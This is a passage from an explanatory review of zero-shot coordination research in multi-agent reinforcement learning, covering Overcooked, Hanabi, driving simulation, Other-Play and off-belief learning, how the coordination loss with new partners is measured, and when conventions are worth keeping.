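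Carroll and colleagues considered whether unfamiliar situations might also explain their main result. Their imitation human behaved less predictably than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped simply by exposing agents to more situations. They thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they had also tested a planning program that made a new joint plan after every step and so could handle any state of the kitchen. The program still did much worse with the imitation human than with itself, apparently because its plans assumed that its partner would move as efficiently as possible. But they tested it in only two kitchens, and accepted that training agents on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the loss.

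### An agent lacks a skill its partner used to supply

Teiletche and colleagues paired their self-play cooperator with four partners, one of which loads onions but doesn't start the pot. With that partner, the cooperator fetched about 22 dishes per episode but served no soup. The only missing step was starting the pot, which the cooperator never did with any of the four partners.

The cooperator's self-play training partners help explain why it was so one-sided. When Teiletche and colleagues paired each of these partners with a copy of itself, fetching and loading onions made up about 80% of the steps they counted. They argue that a cooperator trained with such partners has little reason to practise loading onions, because its partner is always doing it.

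The explanation works less well for starting the pot, which rounded to 0% of steps in eight of the 20 self-play policies. Those partners can hardly have supplied the skill, so some cooperators may have failed to learn it for another reason. As in Mao and Perrault's solo tests, the agent may also have had the skill but waited for its partner.

Even with their own copies, the self-play policies served almost no soup. They earned rewards for smaller steps, such as loading onions, but rarely finished the job. The cooperator's failure shows the danger of practising with a narrow range of partners. It is a poor example of useful specialisation gone wrong, because the cooperator did not come from an efficient team.

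Tomilin and colleagues studied changing roles more directly. Their benchmark, MEAL, tests agents that learn tasks one after another. In one experiment, two agents worked through 20 small kitchens. At the start of each, one became the chef, who could not pick up plates, and the other became the waiter, who could not pick up onions. The assignment was random, so an agent might be the chef in one kitchen and the waiter in the next.

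These pairs scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.90 for pairs without assigned roles, on a scale where 1 is the best a single agent could do alone. Tomilin and colleagues also measured whether experience in earlier kitchens helped agents learn the next one faster than an agent trained only on that kitchen. It helped agents without roles, which had a transfer score of 0.20 (plus or minus 0.08), but gave no clear benefit to agents with roles, which scored −0.05 (plus or minus 0.09). They explain that skills learned in one role were no use in the other. For example, an agent that has only loaded onions has to learn about plates from scratch when it becomes the waiter.

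The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The restrictions reduced output even without any switching, because neither agent could help with the other's work. The chef often had to walk more than the waiter, which slowed the whole kitchen. A better comparison would have included pairs whose restricted roles stayed the same in all 20 kitchens. The transfer scores should also be read with caution, because Tomilin and colleagues report −0.58 elsewhere for the same training method at the same difficulty level, without assigned roles.

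Even without any restrictions, a team can leave one member unskilled. Tomilin and colleagues saw some pairs in which one agent cooked and served everything while the other wandered around. Once the active agent earned a good reward alone, training put little pressure on the other to learn anything useful. If the active agent left, its partner probably could not take over.

Learning to work with a newcomer can also erase an agent's ability to work with earlier partners. In another MEAL experiment, one agent trained with eight partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it learned to work well with each partner, but with ordinary training, its score with that partner collapsed almost as soon as it moved on to the next. Training methods that protected earlier learning reduced this loss considerably. Without them, a group that adapts to a replacement may no longer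 be able to work with the original member if that member returns.

### How bad is the worst partner?

An average over several partners can hide a complete failure with one of them. Teiletche and colleagues therefore also recorded each cooperator's reward with its worst scripted partner. They trained five cooperators with each method. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of these worst-case rewards in Overcooked.

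| Method | Training partners | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | Final policies from separate self-play runs | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| **FCP** | The same kind of policies, plus less-trained versions | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| **MEP** | Policies rewarded for acting differently from each other | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| **CoMeDi** | Policies rewarded for being incompatible with each other | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| **PopPlay** | Programs written by PopGen | 31.2 ± 44.6 |

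PopPlay has the highest mean, but its five runs were very uneven. If no run scored below zero, at least one must have scored above 80 and the other four must have averaged less than 19, so a single run contributed more than half of the total. With only five runs, it is hard to say how much better a typical PopPlay cooperator would be than one trained with CoMeDi. CoMeDi did better with both partners that serve, averaging 141 and 112, while PopPlay averaged 53 with each.

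These rewards don't measure how much soup the team serves either, because the team also earns points for completing smaller steps. The self-play team earned 12 points with the partner that only loads onions, but served no soup. CoMeDi probably also produced almost no soup in its worst case, where the reward was 11.2.

The variety of training partners seems to matter. In a further experiment, Teiletche and colleagues trained every cooperator with eight PopGen partners, some of them duplicates. With only one or two distinct partners, every cooperator scored around zero with at least one scripted partner. With three or more, the average worst-case reward rose, reaching 39 at best.

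It is unclear how well these results predict what would happen with real newcomers. Teiletche and colleagues tested only one Overcooked kitchen and no human partners. In the table of counts, each cooperator behaved almost identically with the two serving scripts, so the scripts are closer to one test than two. All four scripts are also unusually inflexible. A person who had loaded the pot and then watched a partner fetch 22 dishes would probably have started the pot themselves.

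## How large is the loss, and are conventions its cause?

A low score with a new partner may result from incompatible conventions, or from the partner being slow or badly trained. Researchers measure the loss in several ways, and some of these measures do not distinguish between the two causes.

### Three measures of the loss

Suppose a Red cook, whose own crew serves 20 bowls an hour, works with three strangers in turn. The first, a Crimson cook, fills on the left, as Red cooks do. The second, a novice, follows the same rule but is so slow that nobody could serve more than 5 bowls an hour with her. The third, a Blue cook, is as skilled as the Red cook but expects the opposite roles. The numbers are invented.

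| Partner | Bowls served with the Red cook | Shortfall from 20 | Most anyone could serve with this partner | Coordination efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crimson cook** | 17 | 3 | 18 | 94% |
| **Novice** | 4 | 16 | 5 | 80% |
| **Blue cook** | 3 | 17 | 20 | 15% |

The Red cook averages 8 bowls with strangers, so the self-play to cross-play gap is 12. The *worst-case partner score* is the lowest score with any partner in the test, which here is 3. *Coordination efficiency* is the return with a partner divided by the best return anyone could get with that partner:

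η(a, b) = J(a, b) / max J(c, b)

where the maximum is over every possible policy c.

When the Red cook works with the novice, the novice's slowness accounts for 15 of the 16 missing bowls, because even the best possible cook would serve only one more bowl with the novice. With the Blue cook, a better-matched partner would serve 17 more bowls than the Red cook does. The efficiency scores, 80% with the novice and 15% with the Blue cook, show this difference. It is missing from the worst-case score and from the gap, which makes the novice look almost as incompatible as the Blue cook.

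Sriraman and colleagues, who proposed this measure, report a real case of the same kind. In one of their games, two players choose among eight actions for twenty rounds and score whenever they match. The researchers tested agents trained by FCP (practice with a mixture of finished and half-trained partners) with partners that each repeated a single action. The agents earned 95.2% of the maximum return when every match was worth the same, but only 41.8% when some matches were worth less than others. Their efficiency was about 95% in both versions. They matched their partners equally well in both, but earned less in the second because many of the partners kept playing low-scoring actions. Agents from one version of CoMeDi, another training method, did coordinate badly in the game with unequal scores, earning 31.5% of the maximum return with an efficiency of only 55.8%.

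Efficiency is hard to measure because nobody knows the best possible return with a given partner. For partners with one fixed convention, Sriraman and colleagues use the score that the partner gets with a copy of itself. That works in a matching game, but it would fail for Teiletche and colleagues' scripts that only serve soup. Two copies of such a script score zero, but one copy could score well with a partner that loaded the pot. An earlier measure, Best Response Proximity from *ZSC-Eval* (2023), instead compares an agent with approximate best responses to the test partners. If those approximations are poor, the agent will look better than it is.

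*ZSC-Eval* also recommends reporting how scores vary across partners, such as the range of the middle half of scores. This is more informative than an average but leaves out the worst partner, so a complete failure with one partner could still go unnoticed. Like the formal definition of a convention, efficiency depends only on returns, so it cannot show why a pair did badly.

### Which strangers should the test include?

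All three measures depend on the choice of partners. Most studies get their strangers cheaply, by running one training program several times with different random seeds and pairing the results. If a and b are two trained teams, and a₁ is the policy that team a uses in the first position, their cross-play score is

XP(a, b) = ½[J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)]

For the Red and Blue crews, this gives 3, as before. With S seeds, the scores fill an S × S grid. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal cells, and the cross-play score is the average of the other cells.

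This test may understate the loss because the runs differ only by chance. They use the same code, type of neural network and settings, which could push the agents towards the same conventions. In Hanabi, for example, Rainbow agents reached nearly the same strategy in every run, so pairing them with each other would show little about how they play with other partners. In the zero-shot problem, companies agree on a training method but write their own programs, which would differ in many small ways.

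Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, measured how much these differences matter. They used Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options, in a cooperative game called Yokai. They made 22 versions of the training program by varying details such as the type of network, the starting weights and the discount on later rewards. They trained eight seeds of each version, 176 policies in all, then discarded the 11 versions that averaged less than 5 in self-play. Among the remaining versions, they compared two averages:

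- *Within-implementation cross-play* (WIXP) pairs different seeds of the same version.
- *Cross-implementation cross-play* (XIXP) pairs seeds of different versions.

WIXP was 4.89 and XIXP was 4.85, a difference of less than 1%. If ordinary seed tests missed part of the loss, XIXP would be clearly lower than WIXP. Wolski and colleagues conclude that, for Other-Play, pairing seeds is a reasonable substitute for the more demanding XIXP test.

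This is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy. One team wrote all the versions, whereas separate companies might also interpret the method differently. Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary choices, so agents trained with it are less likely to have clashing conventions than agents trained with ordinary self-play. The 95% confidence interval for WIXP runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so there could still be a real difference of a few tenths of a point. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, one zero-shot method and one underlying learning algorithm.

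They also found that a few weak players can distort a cross-play average. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker policies. If every seed plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of those three. A low average could then be mistaken for a sign of clashing conventions when the cause was poor training.

Partners trained with a different method can change the result much more than partners from a different version of the same program. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play methods (IQL, VDN and SAD). The table shows their average scores out of 25.

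| Method | Partners from the same method | Partners from the other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| **IQL** | 13.55 | 12.39 |
| **VDN** | 7.70 | 9.97 |
| **SAD** | 14.12 | 11.32 |

Testing SAD only with agents from other seeds would have understated the loss by nearly three points. The same test would have overstated the loss for VDN, perhaps because the IQL and SAD agents were easier to play with than other VDN agents. So no fixed correction can convert results with other seeds into results with other unfamiliar partners.

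More recent work often uses both kinds of partner. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that cross-play between seeds is not a rigorous test on its own, and adds a score for play with 40 agents from four self-play methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) interprets a small gap as low sensitivity to the partner's seed, a weaker claim than that an agent works well with strangers. It also pairs agents with people and with agents from other methods.

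To find what distinguishes good pairings from bad ones, Yu and colleagues had an agent play with a new partner and calculated how often the agent's training partner would have chosen the same action as the new partner. They did this for all 900 pairings of their 30 agents, including each agent with itself. The more often the training partner and the new partner agreed, the higher the new partner scored with the agent, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91.

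This is consistent with conventions causing the loss, but doesn't establish it. A partner who acts differently from the training partner may have different conventions, but may also be less skilled or lead the agent into situations it has never seen. Separating these causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

### How much of the loss comes from unfamiliar states?

Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the loss in Overcooked. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *OvercookedV2*. They distinguish three causes of the gap between self-play and cross-play performance: weak policies, policies that work well but fail in unfamiliar states, and incompatible conventions.

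They illustrate the difference with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He could always be right without knowing Alice's habits, so the pair doesn't need a convention.

Even so, agents that learned this game in self-play failed with partners they had not trained with. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, and each Bob had learned only what the bulbs for those buttons meant. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. The self-play agents failed in cross-play because Bob had seen too few bulbs, although the failures looked like a clash of private codes.

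To see whether the same was true of Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in each of the five original kitchens by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten with *state augmentation*, which adds states that strangers might produce to the training data. It works as follows:

1. Let every pair of the ten policies play together, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each policy in self-play as usual, but start each episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
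3. Repeat the process ten times during training, keeping the total amount of training the same as before.

Each policy trains only with copies of itself, although an episode may start with the kitchen as a different agent left it, for example with a plate on an unusual counter. The table shows the average scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Gap | Self-play, added states | Cross-play, added states | Gap |
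|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

There was almost no loss in two of the kitchens. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so independently trained agents learn to play in compatible ways. In the other three, the added states reduced the gap by 40%, 87% and 58%. Some pairs failed completely in these three kitchens after ordinary training, but with the added states, none did in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit.

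Gessler and colleagues infer that poor state coverage, meaning too little experience of the states a stranger might produce, caused most of the loss. They conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. This seems right for Forced Coordination. Their claim that the gap nearly closed in every kitchen is too strong, because the gap was still 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit.

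The gap also doesn't capture changes in overall skill. In Coordination Ring, adding states more than doubled the cross-play score, from 96 to 198, but it also raised the agents' score with their usual partners (self-play) by 55 points. Some of the improvement with strangers may therefore reflect greater skill rather than better preparation for strangers.

All ten agents drew their starting states from the same collection, which also complicates the result. If most of the saved states showed cooks moving clockwise, for example, all ten agents would have practised moving clockwise. They might then have come to share a convention without training together, which would have shrunk the gap. Gessler and colleagues argue that keeping the policies apart prevented shared conventions, but it rules out only conventions learned by training together. A cleaner test would give each agent states from a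 different group of strangers.

Clashing conventions and unfamiliar states can also combine to cause a loss. Gessler and colleagues think the loss in Coordination Ring probably arose because there were two equally good strategies, and a partner using one put an agent that had learned the other in unfamiliar states. If so, the agent did badly because its partner's convention led to states it hadn't been trained to handle. Training the agent on more states can remove the loss without making the conventions more alike. For example, in a kitchen where everything is visible, a Red cook who has learned to handle any arrangement of pots and plates can see that the Blue cook is filling the pot and fetch a plate.

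### Kitchens where agents need a signal

An agent that can see the kitchen may still need information that only its partner has. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a new version of Overcooked with several recipes and a sign showing which dish to make. Cooks can see only a short distance, so often only one of them can read the sign. That cook has to let the other know which dish to make, and the team can lose points for delivering the wrong one.

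They designed three types of kitchen, with two layouts of each. In the first type, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe, but she loses points for doing so. The second has no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they go. The third has neither the button nor this feedback, so a cook can learn the recipe only by watching her partner, for example by seeing which ingredients she puts in the pot.

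The table shows the results with ordinary self-play and with added states. Scores below zero mean that the penalties outweighed the rewards.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary training | Gap | Cross-play, added states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Button, simple** | −55 | 210 | −17 | 176 |
| **Button, ring** | −12 | 175 | −16 | 183 |
| **Delivery feedback, simple** | −81 | 220 | −55 | 230 |
| **Delivery feedback, wide** | −30 | 220 | −12 | 142 |
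| **Watching only, simple** | 36 | 138 | 112 | 54 |
| **Watching only, wide** | 40 | 140 | 60 | 138 |

Added states helped a lot in only one kitchen, the simple one where cooks learn by watching. Cross-play scores there rose from 36 to 112. In the wide kitchen with delivery feedback, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell by 78 points, but mostly because the agents did worse with their own partners. Self-play scores fell from 194 to 137, while cross-play scores rose by only 18.

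Recordings of the games show that self-play agents failed with strangers because they had learned arbitrary signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter to tell the partner which dish to make. The agents either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. Suppose an onion on the counter means "make the onion soup" in Ana's crew but "make the other soup" in Cleo's old crew. Ben will make the wrong soup every time Cleo signals, however many kitchens he has practised in.

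The recordings matter because the scores alone would not prove that conventions caused the loss. The agents in these kitchens have a memory, so their actions depend on what they have already seen as well as the current state. Starting them from a stranger's states does not show them a stranger's sequence of actions, so they may still have lacked relevant experience. The recordings are much more direct evidence of a clash, because they show agents using a signal that strangers don't understand, followed by the wrong dish.

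The same experiments show why a small gap is a poor goal. In the simple watching kitchen, the gap was 25 for FCP agents and 54 for agents with added states. The FCP agents had a smaller gap because they did badly with every partner. They averaged 1 point with strangers, while the agents with added states averaged 112.

### Why did independently trained drivers get along?

Some groups of self-play agents lose no output with strangers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes NOMAD, a method that uses self-play to adapt simulated drivers to new cities. The drivers first learned to imitate recorded human driving in one city, such as Boston. They then practised with copies of themselves on maps of another, such as Singapore, and lost reward for straying too far from the behaviour they had imitated.

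Wang and colleagues trained five sets of drivers with different seeds and tested all 25 pairings at 48 saved stages of training across three pairs of cities. Success rates in cross-play and self-play never differed by more than half a percentage point. At the last stage tested for the move from Boston to Singapore, both were 93.9%. Scores for similarity to human driving were also almost identical.

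Wang and colleagues credit the drivers' compatibility to the shared imitation stage and the penalty for departing from it, which kept all the drivers close to the same human-like style. If so, the drivers already shared a convention before self-play began. Their seeds differed, but they all started from the same imitation stage, so this test cannot show that self-play alone would have produced compatible driving. Wang and colleagues also trained drivers without imitation, and these reached their goals about 99% of the time in self-play. Pairing these drivers with each other would test the explanation, but the cross-play tests covered only drivers that had started from imitation.

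The task itself may also explain the result, because it left little room for conventions to clash:

- **Separate goals.** Each car had its own destination and earned its own reward, so most of the job did not depend on anyone else. In the redesigned kitchens, one cook could not know what to make without help from the other.
- **Visible information.** Drivers could see nearby cars and the road, and they had no hidden message to pass on. They also chose each move from what they could see at that moment, including speeds, and kept no memory of earlier signals.
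- **Rules in the map.** The map determined which way traffic ran in each lane, so the drivers did not have to settle one of the most important conventions among themselves.
- **Light traffic.** The density settings that Wang and colleagues fitted to the three cities work out at less than one moving car per kilometre of lane. Many cars would rarely have had to negotiate with another.

The measure of success was also lenient. A driver succeeded by getting within a set distance of its goal before a nine-second episode ended. The simulator let cars carry on after a collision, so two drivers could disagree about who should give way, crash, and both still succeed. The human-likeness score didn't fall in cross-play either, but it combines collisions with many other driving features. Counting collisions separately in self-play and cross-play would be a better test of coordination.

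In another test, only one car used the trained policy, while every other car replayed a recorded human journey. Success rates fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lost conventions, because the trained drivers had learned to merge and give way expecting others to respond. But a replayed car cannot respond to anything, so it will not brake even for a driver who follows the same conventions as the person in the recording. The test therefore changed both the other cars' habits and their ability to react, and cannot show which of these mattered. A test in which the other cars used a human-like policy that reacted to traffic could separate the two effects.

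### What an experiment must hold fixed

Showing that conventions cause a loss requires comparing new partners who differ in their conventions and in as little else as possible. The usual comparison, between a training partner and a stranger, changes too much at once, because the stranger may also be less able, move at a different pace or leave things in unexpected places.

A better comparison is between two cooks whom the Red cook has never met, such as Crimson, who shares Red's convention, and Blue, who does not. Red serves 17 bowls with Crimson and 3 with Blue. Ability cannot explain the difference, because Blue's own crew serves more than Crimson's. Of the 17 bowls lost with Blue, about 3 may result from working with any stranger, leaving up to 14 that may result from the difference in conventions. For this comparison, the kitchen, starting positions and amount of training must also be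 the same.

The experimenter needs to identify each stranger's convention from their behaviour, for example by watching which station they fill from. Sriraman and colleagues' method of grouping policies by their cross-play returns would not work here. That method would put two policies in different groups because they score badly together, so their bad score could not also be evidence that different conventions caused it.

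Unfamiliar states, like the soup in the bottom pot, need to be checked separately as a possible cause of the loss. The experimenter can start two Red cooks in states saved from games between a Red cook and a Blue cook. If the pair soon returns to 20 bowls an hour, the unfamiliar states alone cannot explain the loss.

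## Must agents give up efficiency to work with strangers?

A convention that fails with strangers can still be worth keeping if the group rarely meets any. How rare those meetings must be depends on how well the group could do without the convention.

### The break-even point

Let H be the return that a convention earns with familiar partners, and L the return it earns with strangers. Let M be the return of a strategy that needs no convention and earns the same with anyone. If q is the chance that the partner is new, the convention earns an average of

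(1 − q)H + qL

This is more than M if

q < (H − M) / (H − L)

provided that M lies between L and H. The formula is ordinary arithmetic, not a finding from the research literature. H − M is what the convention adds with familiar partners, and H − L is how far its return falls when a stranger turns up.

For example, the Red crew serves 20 bowls an hour with its own members and 3 with Blue cooks. Suppose that two cooks with no fixed roles, who each do whatever needs doing next, would serve 15 bowls with anyone. The threshold share of Blue partners is then 5/17, or 29%. If one partner in ten is a Blue cook, the Red convention averages 18.3 bowls, so the crew should keep it. If half are Blue cooks, it averages 11.5 bowls, so the crew should drop it.

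The formula compares only averages, so a strategy that brings a small daily gain can score higher even if it carries a risk of rare disaster. It also assumes that an agent treats all partners alike. If Ben can recognise a newcomer, he can keep the fixed roles for Ana and drop them for everyone else. His average is then (1 − q)H + qM, which is at least as good as either strategy alone. So only agents that can't tell who is new, or that have learned only one way to play, have to choose between efficiency and working with strangers.

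### Two games with exact answers

The lever game comes from Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper introducing Other-Play. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, the best they can do is choose at random, which scores 0.1 on average. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1. Nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, so two strangers who each pick one of them match one time in nine and average 0.11. But only one lever is worth 0.9, so two strangers who both go for it always match and score 0.9.

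A pair who have practised together can settle on one of the better levers. Here H is 1, L is 1/9 and M is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.1 divided by 8/9, or about 11%. The convention adds only 0.1 points per game, so the option that earns 0.9 is better on average once more than about 11% of games are with strangers. In 30 training runs, self-play agents earned the full point with their own partners but failed with each other's, while Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both.

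However, the safe lever earns 0.9 only when the partner pulls it too, and it earns nothing with a stranger who has settled on a 1-point lever. The 11% threshold therefore compares a population where every pair has a private convention with one where everybody pulls the safe lever. This comparison suits the zero-shot problem, but it doesn't help an agent like Cleo, who can't influence how her new partner learned to work.

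*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a second game, now known as Cat and Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. The pair gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game, which earns the pair 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns them half a point. Unlike the numbered bulbs in the OvercookedV2 guessing game, this bulb means nothing to Bob unless he and Alice share a code.

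With a shared code they earn 10, and removing the barrier earns them 10 − 5 = 5. If half of all strangers use the opposite code, signalling to a stranger earns 10 or −10 equally often, so it averages 0. The threshold is (10 − 5)/(10 − 0), or 50%. When Hu and colleagues mixed the Alices and Bobs from ten self-play runs, about half of the pairings gained 10 points and the rest lost 10. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) also treat removing the barrier as the best strategy for strangers, but several of the language models they tested signalled with the light instead.

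The even split between codes matters a great deal. If a share s of strangers use Alice's code, signalling earns an average of 20s − 10 with them. This exceeds 5 once s is above 75%, so signalling is then the better choice even if every partner is new. For the same reason, a visitor who already drives on the left can keep doing so among strangers on British roads with little risk.

### Strangers who learn the convention

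A stranger may also pick up the convention during the game. Suppose the partners play T rounds, and the stranger takes k of them to learn it. The pair earn L in each of the first k rounds and H in each of the others, so their average per round is

H − (k/T)(H − L)

Putting this in place of L gives a new threshold:

q < (T/k) × (H − M) / (H − L)

If the right-hand side is above 1, the convention gives a net benefit even when every partner is new. The table shows the thresholds for games of 20 rounds.

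| Rounds the stranger needs | Lever game | Cat and Dog |
|---|---|---|
| **20 (never learns)** | 11% | 50% |
| **10** | 22.5% | 100% |
| **5** | 45% | Always pays |
| **2** | Always pays | Always pays |

In Cat and Dog, one round is enough to reveal Alice's code if Bob finds out whether he guessed correctly. Two strangers who signal would then average 0 in the first round and 10 in the second, the same total they would earn by removing the barrier twice. From the third round on, they would be ahead.

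The lever game is harder because two players who see that they chose different levers may each switch to the other's lever and fail to match again. They need a way to decide who switches and who stays, which is itself a coordination problem.

The extended formula also assumes that the stranger can learn. Many trained agents have fixed policies, so for them k equals T unless their designers trained them to adapt. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people often adapt to each other and form new conventions within a single game, and that their method doesn't capture this.

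### Other-Play

The formula takes M as given, but better training might produce agents that do well with both familiar partners and strangers. Two methods from 2020 and 2021 were meant to do this in Hanabi. Their scores are now outdated, but researchers were still using both methods in 2026.

Other-Play relies on the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, one can swap any of the 1-point levers. In Hanabi, one can swap any of the colours. Self-play looks for the two policies a and b with the highest joint return J(a, b). Other-Play looks for the highest average of J(a, φ(b)), where φ is a random symmetry and φ(b) is policy b with its labels changed to match. Training works as follows:

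1. List the symmetries of the game, which the designer has to supply.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a random relabelling for each agent.
3. Let each agent see and act in its own version of the game, so that one agent's red cards may be the other's blue cards.
4. Update the policies from the shared reward, as in self-play.

A rule such as "red means play your second card" is useless in this training, because the partner may see the red hint as any of the five colours. In the lever game, two agents that each pull a 1-point lever match only one time in nine, so the agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, as long as the two share no labels for otherwise identical options.

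In Hanabi, the researchers added Other-Play to SAD, a self-play method. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was ready to play or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents of each kind, using four network designs and three seeds. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
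| **SAD with the prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and lowered the self-play score by only 0.04, so the agents gave up almost no efficiency. Choosing the safe lever does sacrifice some reward, because the other nine give more, but colour codes in Hanabi seem to have scored hardly any better than what the agents found to replace them.

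The prediction task helped even more than Other-Play when each was used alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encouraged agents to act on the literal content of hints. Swapping colours still allows private codes that treat all colours alike. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and some of its partners had no way of knowing this. Such mismatches were rare among agents with the simplest networks, which cooperated almost perfectly, and more common among agents with more complicated networks.

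The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so its score on that easier test gave little indication of how badly it would do with people.

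### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning instead controls what agents infer from each other's past actions, and it doesn't require a list of symmetries. If Ben tells Ana that one of her Hanabi cards is green, she knows that it is green. If they have agreed to hint only at playable cards, she can also infer that she should play it. The card's colour is *grounded* information because the rules of the game guarantee it, while the inference that she should play the card depends on a convention.

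The method starts from some policy π₀ and produces a new policy π₁. Let h be everything an agent has seen so far. The agent values each action a at

Q(a | h) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) × R(s, a, π₁)

where the sum runs over the possible hidden states s, such as the cards the agent may be holding. P(s | h, π₀) is the probability of s if all past actions came from π₀. R(s, a, π₁) is the expected return from taking action a in state s if everyone follows π₁ afterwards. So the agent interprets the past as if its partner had been playing π₀, but plans for a future in which both of them play π₁.

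At level 1, π₀ chooses its actions at random. A randomly chosen hint conveys only its literal content, so level 1 has no conventions to rely on. Each later level uses the policy from the level below as its π₀. A level 2 agent can therefore assume that its partner's hints were meant to be useful. If the partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent can infer that the partner had a reason.

In Cat and Dog, a level 1 Bob learns nothing from the light. A guess would average 0, so he declines and takes half a point. Alice can foresee this, so signalling is worth 0.5 to her and ending the game is worth 1. She removes the barrier instead, because Bob will then see the animal and guess correctly, which leaves them with 5.

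Alice's choice depends on her expecting Bob to play competently from now on. An older approach has each agent prepare for a partner that also acts randomly in the future. Even after Alice removed the barrier, such a partner would choose blindly between "cat", "dog" and declining, so she would expect an average score of about −4.8 after the points deducted for removing the barrier. Agents trained this way ended the game for 1 point instead.

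Hanabi has far too many possible hands for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues approximated it in 2021:

1. Let agents play with policy π₀, and train a model to predict a player's hidden cards from what the player has seen.
2. While training the new policy, use this model to draw an imaginary hand that π₀ could have produced.
3. Simulate the agent's next action and its partner's reply as if the imaginary hand were real.
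4. Update the policy from the simulated rewards.
5. Once training is finished, use the new policy as π₀ for the next level.

In principle, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ for a given setting of how much the policy randomises. Designers who agree on the starting point should therefore end up with the same policy without exchanging anything else.

This guarantee holds only when players take turns. If two drivers choose a side of the road at the same time, off-belief learning works just like self-play and may settle on either side. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as moving first, but they must agree on the order, and a different order may lead to a different policy.

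The table shows the Hanabi scores. "Rank Bot" is an Other-Play agent that uses number hints to tell its partner which card to play, and "Color Bot" uses colour hints in the same way. "Clone Bot" imitates people's games.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
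| **Off-belief, level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| **Off-belief, level 3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

### Do the higher levels refute the trade-off?

In Hanabi, level 1 gives M a value of about 20.9 points. SAD agents have H = 23.97 and L = 2.52, so the break-even point is about 14%. A group that meets strangers in fewer than one game in seven would therefore do better with SAD's private codes than with no conventions.

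There is no such reason to choose SAD over level 4, which scores slightly higher with familiar partners and over 21 points higher when each plays with strangers trained by its own method. This comparison is rough because the SAD agents had different networks. Other-Play used the same network as off-belief learning, and its self-play score was 0.04 higher than level 4's, a difference that could be due to chance.

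In Hanabi, agents can get better with familiar partners without getting worse with strangers trained by the same method, so the trade-off between the two is not strict. Between levels 1 and 4, the self-play score rose by 3.18 points and the cross-play score rose by 2.91.

However, the higher levels succeed with those strangers because separate training runs arrive at much the same conventions, but other partners may follow different ones. Between levels 2 and 4, the self-play score rose by 0.69 and the score with Color Bot rose by about three points, while the score with Rank Bot fell by 1.53. The agents were probably learning to treat colour hints as instructions to play, which works with Color Bot but misleads them with Rank Bot.

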